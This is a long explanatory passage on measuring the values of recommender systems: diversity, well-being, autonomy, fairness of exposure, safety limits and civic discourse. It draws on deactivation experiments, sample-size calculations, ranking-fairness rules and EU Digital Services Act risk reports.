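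*D-RDW* (2025) builds diversity into the selection method by using random walks, which move step by step through a network of connected items. In a test on Danish news data, it scored highest on almost all the RADio metrics. The articles in that dataset were not evenly split by party or sentiment, so the researchers aimed for recommendations that diverged strongly from it. This is risky because divergence measures how much the recommendations differ from the dataset, not whether they are more balanced. If the available articles split 60/40, an even feed diverges from them by only 0.007 bits, while an 80/20 feed that exaggerates the majority diverges by 0.035. A team that only maximized divergence would choose the 80/20 feed. *D-RDW* also reports conventional measures of the spread across parties, which provide some protection against this mistake. A simpler safeguard would be to minimize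 the distance to the distribution the newsroom wants.

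## Why are well-being and autonomy hard to measure?

Well-being and autonomy are hard to measure because they are characteristics of users rather than of the feed, and much of what determines them happens when people aren't using the service. A company has to ask users about their lives or guess from what they do on the platform. Diversity is easier to measure because a news service can inspect its own feed.

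### What counts as well-being

Stray and colleagues report little consensus on how to define well-being. For a long time, the usual proxies were objective conditions such as employment, low crime and economic prosperity. More recent definitions combine these with how people judge their own lives and how they feel.

The catalogue's appendix suggests three psychological scales. The Satisfaction with Life Scale measures how people judge their lives, using statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". The Positive and Negative Affect Scales measure feelings, and people report how far they felt interested, distressed, excited or upset over the past week. The Scale of Psychological Wellbeing covers purpose in life, self-acceptance, good relationships and autonomy, so a team that used it to measure well-being and tracked autonomy separately could count autonomy twice.

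These scales can move in opposite directions. A student who gives up social media to revise for an exam may feel worse for a month but be more satisfied with her life a year later. A team that measured last week's feelings might favour funny videos, while one that measured purpose in life might favour courses and volunteering. The appendix's definition includes both passing pleasure and lasting satisfaction, but gives no guidance on how much of one to give up for the other.

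Differences in definition also help explain why research on social media and well-being seems contradictory. Studies have measured well-being as self-esteem, life satisfaction, civic engagement, social capital and satisfaction with the product. Stray and colleagues cite a study of over 2,000 college students in which social media use was associated with higher life satisfaction and social trust, and another that followed people over time and found a fall in self-reported mental health of 5% to 8% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). Both findings could be correct, since someone can trust other people more and still be more anxious.

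### One ranking change in a whole life

Suppose a video platform stops recommending celebrity gossip and wants to know whether its users are better off. It could ask them whether the conditions of their lives are excellent, but their answers will depend on their health, marriages and rent, and perhaps very slightly on the change in recommendations. Some users will also watch the same gossip in another app, a difficulty Stray raised in the Tech Policy Press interview.

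The effects may also be slow to appear. Users can take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender, according to Stray and colleagues. In 2019 Facebook ran an experiment that removed the quality terms from its ranking, such as predictions of clickbait, and found that people used the platform less. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee and now managing director of the Neely Center at the University of Southern California, said in the same Tech Policy Press interview that the benefit of keeping those terms took two years to show. The experiment measured platform use, which Facebook records automatically. Satisfaction with life could take at least as long to change, and other events in people's lives could affect it in the meantime.

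Iyer also said that companies had tried to improve users' answers to general questions about well-being by changing how content is ranked, and had broadly failed. Even users' satisfaction with the company's own product is hard to improve this way. Ranking may have little effect on well-being, or the tests may be too weak to detect the effect. One way to find out is to test a much larger change than any ranking team would make, such as taking the platform away from users altogether.

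### Turning off Facebook and Instagram

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their subjective well-being rose. They spent less time online and more time on other activities, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news and became less politically polarized, so the result looks better or worse depending on which of the catalogue's values is used to judge it.

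A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) describe it as the largest of its kind. Meta employees worked on it with unpaid academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text. The main samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers randomly chose 27% of them to be offered $150 for staying off it for six weeks. The others were offered $25 for staying off for only the first week. The comparison covers the remaining five weeks, when only the first group was away.

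Afterwards, participants reported how much of the time over the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the three answers into an index. Deactivating Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. For both platforms, happiness changed most and anxiety least. The Facebook result remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes in the wider study, but the Instagram result did not.

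These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. An analysis of 419 trials of psychological treatments found an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times as much. Some groups may have gained more. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111, which fits public worries about young women. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences among the four age and gender groups were not quite significant (p = 0.062).

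The study also shows how much other things affect people's mood. Around the election, emotional state in the control groups was 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse than in September or December. Republicans scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than otherwise similar Democrats. A company that measured its users' mood before and after a ranking change, without a control group, could easily mistake the effect of an election for the effect of the change. Comparing heavy users with light users is also unreliable, because unhappy people may spend more time online. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results were biased in unpredictable directions.

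The results may not generalize far, because fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Participants also knew they were in a study, and they left while most of their friends stayed, which is different from everyone leaving at once. The three questions cover only feelings, so they don't show whether participants judged their lives to be better or found more purpose in them.

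Even a perfect deactivation experiment would test the whole platform, not just its recommender. People who leave Facebook lose their friends' posts, their groups and the advertisements along with the ranking. They also move to other apps. Deactivation cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total time on phone apps by only about 9 minutes. Instagram use fell by 20 minutes a day, with no significant change in total app time. The Instagram experiment therefore largely compared Instagram with other apps, many of which also have recommenders. The difference in well-being could be close to zero even if every one of those recommenders made people miserable. A recommender could also have the opposite effect from the platform as a whole, if good ranking improves a platform that people would otherwise enjoy less.

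A test of the recommender would keep both groups on the platform and show them differently ranked feeds. In the 2024 interview, Stray described one such project, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which invites researchers to submit ranking algorithms and tests them through a browser extension. A ranking change is a much smaller intervention than deactivation, so its effect on mood will usually be smaller too, and harder to detect statistically.

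### How many people a test needs

Suppose a company compares two equal groups of n people and measures well-being in standard deviations. Chance alone will make the groups' averages differ, typically by about √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs d to be about 2.8 times that amount. Solving for n gives:

n ≈ 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

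Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people needed.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group | Comparable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | about 220 | An average psychological treatment |
| 0.060 | about 4,400 | Leaving Facebook |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | Between leaving Facebook and leaving Instagram |
| 0.041 | about 9,500 | Leaving Instagram |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | A ranking change with a sixth of the effect of leaving Facebook |

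By this rule, even the 2025 study was only just large enough. About 13,500 people finished the Instagram experiment, but because the groups were unequal in size, it had roughly the statistical power of an experiment with two groups of 5,300, which can reliably detect an effect of 0.055. Adjusting for how people had felt at the start made smaller effects detectable, but 0.041 was still near the limit.

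A large platform could recruit 320,000 people for a ranking test. About 6% of the Facebook users who saw Meta's invitation clicked on it. At that rate, the platform would need to send around five million invitations, assuming everyone who clicked also answered. A regional newspaper or a university team couldn't reach that many people, and even a large platform can't interrupt millions of users with a survey for each of the many changes it tests.

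A test that finds no effect is therefore hard to interpret. With 6,400 people per group, an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.035 in either direction. An improvement of 0.02 in the Facebook study's units would be roughly equivalent to 17 people in every thousand moving one step up the happiness question, say from "sometimes" to "often". This test couldn't reliably detect an improvement that small, but the improvement would be worth having on a platform with a billion users.

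The length of the catalogue also makes measurement harder. If a team tested a change that had no effect against one indicator for each of the 32 values, it would expect 1.6 indicators to look significant by chance at the 5% level. It could adjust for the number of tests, as Allcott and colleagues did, but it would then need even more people to detect a real effect.

### Asking some users and predicting the rest

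Companies have had more success with questions about particular items than with questions about people's lives. YouTube has asked viewers whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading, and Facebook has asked whether a post was worth their time. Only a small fraction of users ever see such questions, so the company uses their answers to train a model that predicts how any user would answer about any item, based on the user's past behaviour and the item's properties. The ranking score can then include these predicted answers alongside predicted clicks. Stray said in the Tech Policy Press interview that both predictions use the same technology. With surveys, though, the company can choose a question that comes closer to measuring what it cares about.

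In 2022, Stray and colleagues described this method as common in industry but almost absent from public research. Two years later, Iyer said that surveys about items had been helpful across companies. His testimony is useful because he did this work himself, but the successes he mentions are mostly improvements in the quality of what people see, and they don't show that users became happier.

The predictions are only proxies for the answers and need regular checks against new answers, as the news service's diversity model does. If the model overrates some videos and underrates others, ranking by its predictions will push the overrated ones to the top. A model that is accurate on average may therefore overrate the videos people actually see, so the company should check its predictions for those videos.

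Small changes in a question's wording can change survey results, different demographic groups may use the same response scale differently, and people tend to give answers that others would approve of. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. For example, participants in the 2025 deactivation study were more liberal and more active in civic life than Facebook and Instagram users in general. Researchers can give more weight to under-represented groups, as that study did, but this corrects only for characteristics they have measured.

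Stray and colleagues hope to go further by adapting established social science scales, including those for well-being, and training models to predict people's answers. This is much harder than predicting an answer about one video. Someone who sees 200 posts a day sees 5,600 in four weeks, so her single answer about that period gives the model almost no information about which posts helped. A question asked straight after a video avoids this problem but misses regret felt only the next morning. Predicting survey answers works best for judgements people can make on the spot, and these leave out much of what the three well-being scales cover.

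### Four meanings of autonomy

Autonomy is also hard to measure because people use the word to mean different things. It can mean that a person feels in control of their feed, actually has control of it, acts on preferences they would endorse after thinking about them, or is free from manipulation. A platform could provide any one of these without the others.

The feeling of control is the easiest to measure. One of the catalogue's indicators for control is agreement with the statement "I feel in control of my news feed," which Stray and colleagues take from a 2018 study by Vaccaro and co-authors. In that same study, placebo controls that worked at random pleased users, which is a good reason not to rely on this indicator alone. Users can also fail to perceive the effects of controls that do work. In another experiment Stray and colleagues cite, users could adjust how diverse their feed was,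 but the diversity they perceived was unrelated to the feed's actual diversity.

An engineer can test for actual control by changing a setting and comparing the feeds before and after. This shows whether the setting changes the feed, but not whether the change is what the user meant. A user who asks for less football may or may not want to lose news of players' political protests, and may want the change for tonight or for good. Stray and colleagues mention a proposed design that would help by showing users which items a setting will add or remove before they commit to it.

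Counting how often people use the settings doesn't help much either, because the many who never touch them may be happy with the default, unaware that the settings exist, or convinced that they do nothing. A simpler design can help, such as the small X that removes a post on Facebook and Instagram, which Stray cited in the Tech Policy Press interview. People use it considerably more than other controls, and their use of it agrees well with what they say about posts in surveys. But removing one post at a time gives a user little control over what her feed shows overall.

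Iyer was describing considered preferences when he contrasted what people want with "what they want to want". A man may watch an hour of arguments every night and wish he watched only ten minutes. The appendix's main indicator here is a self-efficacy scale with the statement "It is easy for me to stick to my aims and accomplish my goals". Like the life satisfaction scale, it covers a whole life, so his answer will depend far more on his job and character than on his feed. The other suggested scale has even less to do with recommenders, since it includes autonomy from family loyalties.

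Manipulation is probably the hardest of the four to measure. Stray and colleagues use the word for unwanted changes in attitudes or behaviour, even when nobody intended them. A system that plans long sequences of recommendations might learn to make users more predictable, because predictable people are easier to keep engaged. Simulations built on various assumptions have produced polarizing shifts of this kind, but evidence from real platforms is mixed.

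Asking people afterwards won't settle whether a recommender changed their tastes in a way they didn't want. Someone who gradually acquired a taste for conspiracy videos from a recommender may now say that he values them and chose them freely, though he might have been appalled by them before. But people's tastes also change for good reasons, and someone who learned to love opera from a streaming service has no reason to object. Researchers would need to know what users wanted beforehand and compare them with similar people who saw a different feed. They would still have to decide which changes are objectionable.

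### Why clicks can't tell them apart

Four people might each watch 40 short videos before bed. The first planned to spend the evening this way and is glad he did. The second used a setting to ask for fewer videos, but the setting does nothing. The third meant to stop after five. The fourth had no interest in such videos until the app encouraged it for months. The platform could have identical viewing records for all four, although only the first clearly has autonomy in every sense. A record of settings would help identify the second man's problem, but only if someone had checked whether the setting worked.

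Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose. Stray and colleagues list reasons why this inference can fail, including addiction, poor information, coercion and lowered expectations. People may also want something that nobody offers. For example, a reader may click on the least bad of ten headlines without liking it.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model of one such failure. Users in the model have inconsistent preferences because one part of the mind is impulsive and responds to the next item, while another is deliberate and cares whether the time is well spent. The platform wants to give users as much value as possible but can observe only their engagement.

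In a simplified version with invented numbers, a woman opens an app and watches one video that is worth 3 points to her deliberate self. After each video, she impulsively watches another with probability p and otherwise closes the app. Each extra video lowers the session's value by 0.2 points because she would rather be doing something else. On average, she watches N = 1/(1 − p) videos and the session is worth 3 − 0.2(N − 1) points.

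| Probability of another video (p) | Average videos watched | Value to her deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −0.8 |

As the videos become harder to resist, viewing rises tenfold while the value of the session falls below zero. Her deliberate self then deletes the app. In the original model, too, changes to a platform steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit, so the platform's data would show only success before they leave.

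The middle row also weakens the argument that people who return to a product for months must be getting something out of it. She keeps coming back because she does get something, since 1.2 is more than zero, but she would be better off with the less compelling version. Her return shows only that the app is better than nothing.

More viewing isn't always a bad sign. If each extra video added 0.2 points for her instead of subtracting 0.2, the session with 20 videos would be the best of the three. The platform would see the same viewing figures in both cases, so it would need other evidence, such as surveys, to tell them apart. The model also doesn't show how many real users resemble this woman. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people used social media less when they could set limits on their future screen time, which suggests that at least some do.

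### Is it paternalistic to override clicks?

A platform that followed this model would sometimes show people less of what they click on, and many users would object. The woman chose to watch, and a company is now telling her that she didn't really want to. Its employees have no special insight into how she should spend her evenings, and silly videos may be exactly what she needs to relax after work. Surveys don't fully answer this objection, because people like to give respectable answers. Someone may tell a researcher that she wants more documentaries when she doesn't really want to watch any.

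In the Tech Policy Press interview, Iyer answers that "Not making a choice is still a choice." A feed ranked by clicks favours impulse over deliberation, and a company chose to build it that way. Iyer is right, but this shows only that clicks are no more neutral than other measures, not that the company may replace them with whatever it thinks best.

Whether an app can fairly be accused of paternalism depends largely on whose judgement replaces the user's clicks. If a user sets a 30-minute limit and the app enforces it, the app is following her own instruction, so the accusation is weak. It is stronger if the app shows her fewer gossip videos because people like her said in a survey that they regretted watching them, and stronger still if the staff simply think gossip is bad for people. The eating-disorder case is difficult partly because the user's explicit request is in question, not just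 her clicks.

Most users will never set a limit, so the company has to decide how to weigh clicks against predicted survey answers. It could ask a sample of users which of the two they would prefer it to follow. Their answers would have the usual faults of surveys, but the company would at least have consulted some users about how it treats them.

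## Why do fairness, safety and civic discourse resist a single measure?

Fairness, safety and civic discourse concern relations between people. A company could know exactly how satisfied each user was and still not know whether its recommender gave musicians fair exposure or helped a mob find someone to harass, because satisfaction scores don't show who gained at whose expense.

### Fair to users or fair to creators

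The only indicator of fairness in the catalogue's appendix is "fairness metrics", a large family of measures that often conflict. Stray and colleagues explain that the measures conflict partly because different people want different things from the system. Users want service as good as other users get, and creators want a fair share of exposure.

Suppose a music service has 900 pop fans and 100 folk fans. In one sense, it treats its users fairly if both groups are equally happy with their recommendations. But the folk fans might be happy with songs by the same three famous singers, while 200 other folk musicians have almost no listeners. The service could help those musicians by playing their songs to pop fans, but many pop fans would then get worse recommendations and the folk fans would gain nothing. A measure of equal service to users would get worse as a measure of fair exposure for musicians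 improved.

### Six applicants for one job

Fairness to creators also has several definitions. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate them with a website that shows employers six applicants for a software job, three men and three women. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable. The men score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and the women score 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77.

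Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women. Employers pay less attention to lower positions, and a common formula for this is:

exposure at rank r = 1 / log₂(1 + r)

The six positions then get 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. The men's average exposure is about 0.71 and the women's is about 0.39. The women are less than 4% less relevant on average, but they get 45% less exposure. (The paper prints slightly different relevance scores in two places, but these reproduce its results. Its text puts the women's shortfall at 30%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

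Singh and Joachims consider three rules for correcting this. "Demographic parity" requires both groups to have the same average exposure. The "disparate treatment" rule requires exposure in proportion to relevance:

exposure of men / relevance of men = exposure of women / relevance of women

Both sides of this equation use group averages. The table compares the first two rules with ordinary sorting. The last column uses an invented case with a wider gap, in which every member of the first group still scores above every member of the second.

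| Rule | Average exposure when relevance is 0.81 and 0.78 | Average exposure when relevance is 0.80 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0.71 and 0.39 | 0.71 and 0.39 |
| Equal exposure | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 0.56 and 0.54 | 0.68 and 0.42 |

Only the proportional rule depends on the size of the gap in relevance. Sorting gives the same result whether the women are slightly or much less relevant, and equal exposure doesn't depend on relevance at all.

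The remaining rule, "disparate impact", requires each group's click rate to be proportional to its relevance. In the paper's simple model, an applicant's expected clicks equal exposure multiplied by relevance. Relevance therefore appears on both sides of the equation and nearly cancels out, so for these six applicants the rule is almost the same as requiring equal exposure.

No single order of the six applicants gives both groups exactly the same exposure, so the website has to show different orders to different employers. For example, it could put the men first for half of the employers and the women first for the other half. Singh and Joachims calculate the mixture of orders that is most useful to employers, measuring usefulness as the sum of the applicants' relevance, weighted by exposure. Equal exposure lowers this total by only 0.4%.

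The loss can be much larger. If the women scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would require the same mixture as before, but the ranking would lose more than a fifth of its usefulness. The proportional rule would be impossible to satisfy, because it would require the women's average exposure to be about 0.03, and even the bottom three positions average 0.39.

Whether a ranking was fair also depended on the rule when Singh and Joachims ranked real news articles from two sources. Sorting by relevance nearly satisfied the proportional rule, but equal exposure required moving the lower-ranked source's top article from fifth place to first or second.

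### What each rule assumes

Equal exposure makes most sense to people who distrust the relevance scores. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) links it to the assumption that measured performance differs from people's true effort. Singh and Joachims note that the gap between the men and the women could come entirely from 3% of employers being biased against women. Sorting by relevance would then turn a small bias into a large loss of opportunity for women, and the proportional rule would still pass on some of the bias. If the scores are accurate, though, equal exposure takes attention away from applicants whom more employers want.

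The proportional rule uses relevance to measure how much exposure someone deserves. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, point out that researchers have used relevance to stand for worthiness without adequately defining worthiness. Nobody can observe worthiness directly, so platforms use proxy scores. On a social media feed, the score is often predicted engagement. Giving posts exposure in proportion to that score would reward a misleading headline for being clickable, and the result could still count as fair under the rule.

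Group averages also hide differences between individuals. When the men come first, the top man gets twice the exposure of the third, although their relevance differs by only 0.02. A ranking can satisfy a rule about men and women and still leave this gap. *Equity of Attention* (2018) addresses the problem for individuals, such as Uber drivers and musicians on Spotify, whose income may depend on their position. It proposes matching each person's attention to their relevance over a series of rankings, since only one person can be at the top of each.

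A rule about each group's share of the places has a different weakness. In a case from *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023), two groups were expected to have the same number of relevant candidates. A method that guaranteed one group a minimum share of the top places still selected far fewer relevant candidates from one group than from the other.

Singh and Joachims conclude that there is probably no single definition of a fair ranking and that the right rule depends on the application. Job applicants, for example, have a claim to exposure that library books do not. This seems right, so an auditor who calls a recommender "fair" says very little without naming the rule and the people concerned.

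### Three kinds of safety in one entry

The catalogue's single entry for safety requires a system to be reliable, to keep users from feeling harassed and not to add to their stress. A recommender can meet some of these requirements and fail others. It could work as its engineers intended and still show a user abuse aimed at them. It could also add to a reader's stress by showing them an accurate report about a war, even if nobody has harassed them.

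The entry's only indicator is the "sense that most people can be trusted". Researchers call this general social trust, and the usual survey question asks whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The answer is unrelated to whether a system is reliable and only weakly related to harassment. A person who receives threats online may still trust most people, and growing up in a violent town may lead someone to trust nobody even if they have never had an unpleasant message. *Dependent Variables*, a list of outcomes that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a browser-extension project, planned to measure, includes the same question under conflict, where it fits better.

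Averages can also hide serious harm, which often falls on a few people. If 1% of users received threats and their trust fell by 20 points on a 100-point scale, average trust would fall by only 0.2 points. Stray and colleagues mention the human rights abuses in Myanmar, where the military spread hate speech and disinformation about the Rohingya minority on social media. A survey of the whole population could have missed the danger to the Rohingya, particularly if people in the majority trusted one another.

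### Safety as a limit

A service can usually improve by offering more knowledge, connection or inspiration. Maximizing safety makes less sense, because the safest feed is an empty one. Most people want a recommender to keep serious harm below some level and then be as useful as possible. In other words, the designer should choose the ranking with the highest usefulness for which

harm ≤ limit

Designers could instead subtract harm from a ranking's score, as they do with clickbait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ranking A has a usefulness of 100 and shows people 2 threats per million views, while ranking B has a usefulness of 104 and shows them 10. If each threat per million views subtracts 0.4 points, A scores 99.2 and B scores 100. The company would choose B, accepting five times as many threats for a small gain in usefulness. A limit of 5 threats per million views would rule out B,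 however useful it was.

The limit hides the same trade-off, since someone presumably chose 5 instead of 4 because 4 would have meant giving up too much. It still has a practical advantage, because the company makes the decision once and a product team that wants more engagement next month can't reverse it by finding a more popular ranking.

Anyone setting the limit also has to decide whose exposure counts. A platform on which a million people each see 100 posts a day could show 500 threats a day and stay within a limit of 5 per million posts seen. Those could be one threat each for 500 people or 50 each for ten people, which is much worse for the ten. The total also counts a threat the same whether its target or a stranger sees it. A sensible limit would therefore cover the worst-affected individuals as well as the whole platform.

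Platforms set most of these limits through their moderation rules, and many consult outside experts, according to Stray and colleagues. Parents and users can set stricter limits with the platform's controls. Legislators decide which content is illegal, but they often don't specify how strict other limits should be. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) repeat the Digital Services Act's requirement for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, a standard with no numerical threshold.

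Companies can therefore set very different limits under the same law. Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes*, report that X treated restrictions on content as risks in themselves in its first risk assessment. That concern is defensible because safety and expression conflict, but a company that gives it more weight will tolerate more abuse.

### Four measures of civic discourse

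Civic discourse is, roughly, how people talk about public affairs. The catalogue covers it in several entries, where the suggested measures are news quizzes for knowledge, voter turnout for civic engagement, and polarization scales for tolerance. Researchers also measure incivility, usually with software that labels insults and threats. The table shows how each measure could improve without public discussion getting better.

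| Measure | Typical indicator | A misleading improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other | People go off their own party and warm to nobody |
| Incivility | The share of posts that contain insults or threats | People stop discussing politics |
| Knowledge | Scores on a quiz about recent news | People follow events but never discuss them |
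| Participation | Turnout, peaceful demonstrations, hours of volunteering | Hatred of the other side brings people out to vote |

Affective polarization is usually measured with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's members from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A woman who gives her own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. The gap falls to 50 whether she warms to the other party by 10 points or cools towards her own by 10, but only the warming clearly makes her more tolerant.

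The four measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a council plans to close a school, and a local feed fills with angry posts about it. Hundreds of parents attend their first council meeting, and many of them have read the budget. Many have also called the councillors liars, and they now dislike the governing party more than before. Knowledge and participation have improved, but incivility and affective polarization have worsened. If the feed had hidden the angry posts, the town might have stayed calm, but the parents might not have come to the meeting.

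In one experiment, Americans who left Facebook before the 2018 elections became less polarized but knew less about the news. The effect on polarization can also vary by place. Stray and colleagues cite a comparable study in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where leaving social media increased ethnic polarization, possibly because people had less contact with other groups.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) call disagreement a basic feature of democracy and want to make conflict constructive rather than remove it. They worry about disagreement that turns into loyalty to one's own side and hostility to the other, because it may weaken support for democratic norms and lead to violence. But they acknowledge that other scholars have found only limited evidence for this connection. If those scholars are right, a lower polarization score may mean that people dislike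 one another less without democracy being any safer.

### What the Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured

The challenge's planned outcomes are a concrete attempt to deal with these difficulties. Its researchers did not choose one measure of civic discourse. Among other things, they planned to record:

- how warmly participants felt towards members of each party
- whether participants thought political violence or threats by their own party could be justified, and what they believed the average member of each party would say
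- whether they found it hard to see things from the other party's point of view, and thought it important to try
- whether they could tell real headlines from invented ones in a ten-question quiz
- how toxic the posts were that they wrote or responded to, according to software

This is a good selection for studying hostility. It measures people's own views on violence separately from what they believe their opponents think, which matters because someone who wrongly believes that the other side wants violence may become more willing to support it. The selection is weaker on participation. The project planned to record clicks and comments on political posts, but the list has no question about voting, volunteering or going to a meeting, so a ranking that made people calmer and less active could look like a success.

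The researchers also had to decide how to combine questions. They planned to treat comfort with having close friends in the other party as a secondary outcome, but in the published study they included it in the main polarization index. Neither choice is obviously wrong. Budak (2026), in a lecture also called *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, discussed how difficult it is to construct outcomes and the project's reliance on toxicity scores.

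In the six-month field test, the five alternative rankings together slightly reduced affective polarization but had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy or support for violence. Users also reported slightly worse experiences. A single civic discourse score would have hidden these differences. The score might have fallen if it weighted polarization and user experience equally, but it would have risen if most of the weight were on polarization.

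### Civic discourse in the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms in the EU to assess four categories of risk. PPC Land's *systemic risk* lists them: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and freedom of expression; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and effects on areas such as gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors. Fairness and safety appear in several of these categories, while civic discourse is named in only one.

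Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to consider "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse but doesn't specify a measure. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, describes the protected interests as "vaguely-defined and contestable values". The digital rights group EFF warns that such subjective categories invite politicization. For instance, a government could describe its critics' posts as a danger to civic discourse. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* raises the concern that one stakeholder, such as the platforms, could gain control of the definition early on.

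Leaving the term open has some merit. Reich and Calabrese think the lack of fixed guidelines may have helped the first round of reports reveal problems that a rigid format would have missed. But they also found that each company used a different method, which made the reports hard to compare.

The companies published those first reports in November 2024. Meta's report on Facebook divided its risks into 19 problem areas and 122 separate risks, and linked 11 of the areas to civic discourse and elections. TikTok put civic discourse and elections in its top tier of priorities but called their impact moderate. X scored risks for probability and severity, and broke severity down into scope, scale and how far the harm could be remedied. These precise-looking numbers mostly reflect how the companies sorted and judged the risks. Reich and Calabrese could not tell how X had calculated its scores, and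 found no sign of an independent check.

The reports also said little about ordinary political discussion. Reich and Calabrese found that the reports focused on elections and disinformation and largely overlooked incivility, polarization, echo chambers and the over-removal of political posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* also criticizes the first round as vague about data, metrics and methods.

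X argued that it is difficult to establish whether a platform has affected an election. This is a fair point about election results, since nobody can rerun an election with a different feed, but it doesn't justify measuring nothing. The Act covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, and a platform can test two rankings on random groups of users to see which shows more insults or more false claims about how to vote.

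The second set of reports, from November 2025, did not satisfy the critics either. Two civil-society organisations, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, reviewed them in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026). They rated Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X on four benchmarks, using a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". No company scored above the middle rating, "limited", on any benchmark. Meta scored "very weak" and the others "weak" on whether outsiders could assess how effective their measures were. The review lists the questions behind each benchmark but doesn't explain how the answers produced a rating, so its scores also depend largely on judgement.

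Its more specific complaints are easier to check. The platforms listed many measures against risks but published no baseline figures and no results showing whether the measures had worked. They gave no indicators of polarization, no figures for how far their recommenders amplified civic content, and no metrics for the diversity of what users saw. According to Liberties and EPD, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, expressly declined to set benchmarks in its report on the first round. Much therefore depends on the platforms' assessments of themselves. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, which reviews recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland, also stresses this weakness.

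Publishing the missing figures would help, but someone would still have to interpret them. Liberties' *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse* lists unequal amplification of competing candidates as a risk. Suppose one party has 40% support and another has 10%. Equal exposure would split their combined exposure 50/50, while exposure in proportion to support would split it 80/20. These are the same two rules that gave different results for the job applicants, and a platform that followed one could breach the other.

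Liberties and EPD want the Board to set clearer benchmarks. A public body that chose a target for polarization or party exposure would gain influence over political debate, which is close to what EFF fears. A less risky rule would require platforms to publish several indicators, calculated in the same way, without targets. Outsiders could then see, for example, that a change in ranking had reduced insults but also cut the reach of small parties.

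## Which values and which people are missing?

Fairness and civic discourse are hard to measure, but many people are trying. Other values get much less attention. Some have only a sparse entry in the 2022 catalogue. Others appear on many lists, but researchers rarely check whether a recommender serves them. Some concerns and groups of people have no entry.

### Entries with little in them

Stray and colleagues discuss the five societal values (progress, labour, tradition, environmental sustainability and duty) in one three-sentence paragraph, but give well-being more than a page. The appendix has a row for each societal value, though some of these rows would help a designer much more than others.

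Progress has the emptiest row, with no known design. For tradition, the suggested indicator is the percentage of locally produced content. A radio service could raise that percentage without playing traditional music, for example by playing local bands' covers of foreign hits. Environmental sustainability is covered better, with suggestions to measure the carbon footprint of products, direct users towards climate-friendly options, and report how much energy the software uses. A travel site could, for example, rank a train above a flight that takes about as long.

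These values seldom came up at the workshop or in the literature, but that may be mainly because of where the authors looked. They concentrated on social media, news and entertainment, and recruited participants through an organisation concerned with AI. A workshop of online retailers and trade unions would probably have spent longer on labour and sustainability, since shopping recommendations affect what people buy and therefore what factories make.

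Leaving a space blank is more honest than filling it with a weak suggestion, and a researcher looking for a topic might welcome the gap. But a product team in a hurry will start with the rows that offer something to build, so the rows with few suggestions will probably not gain many more. A value with few or no suggestions isn't always neglected in practice. Entertainment has no row in the appendix, but streaming services already try to entertain people.

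### Forty values in the research on news

News is a good field to search for neglected values because researchers have discussed the values of news recommenders a great deal. For *Where are the Values?* (2024), a systematic review of this research, Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues searched the Scopus database in April 2022 for English-language papers on news recommendation and found 609. They kept the 183 that dealt with at least one value other than accuracy. Accuracy here means how well a system predicts what people will click or like, not whether the news is true.

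Two of the four reviewers coded each paper independently and then settled their differences. This produced 40 values. Three of the reviewers then wrote the values on sticky notes and moved them around a table until they agreed on five groups.

| Group | Number of values | Most common values (mentions) | Total mentions | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | 12 | Recency (39), location (19), democracy (10) | 91 | 75 |
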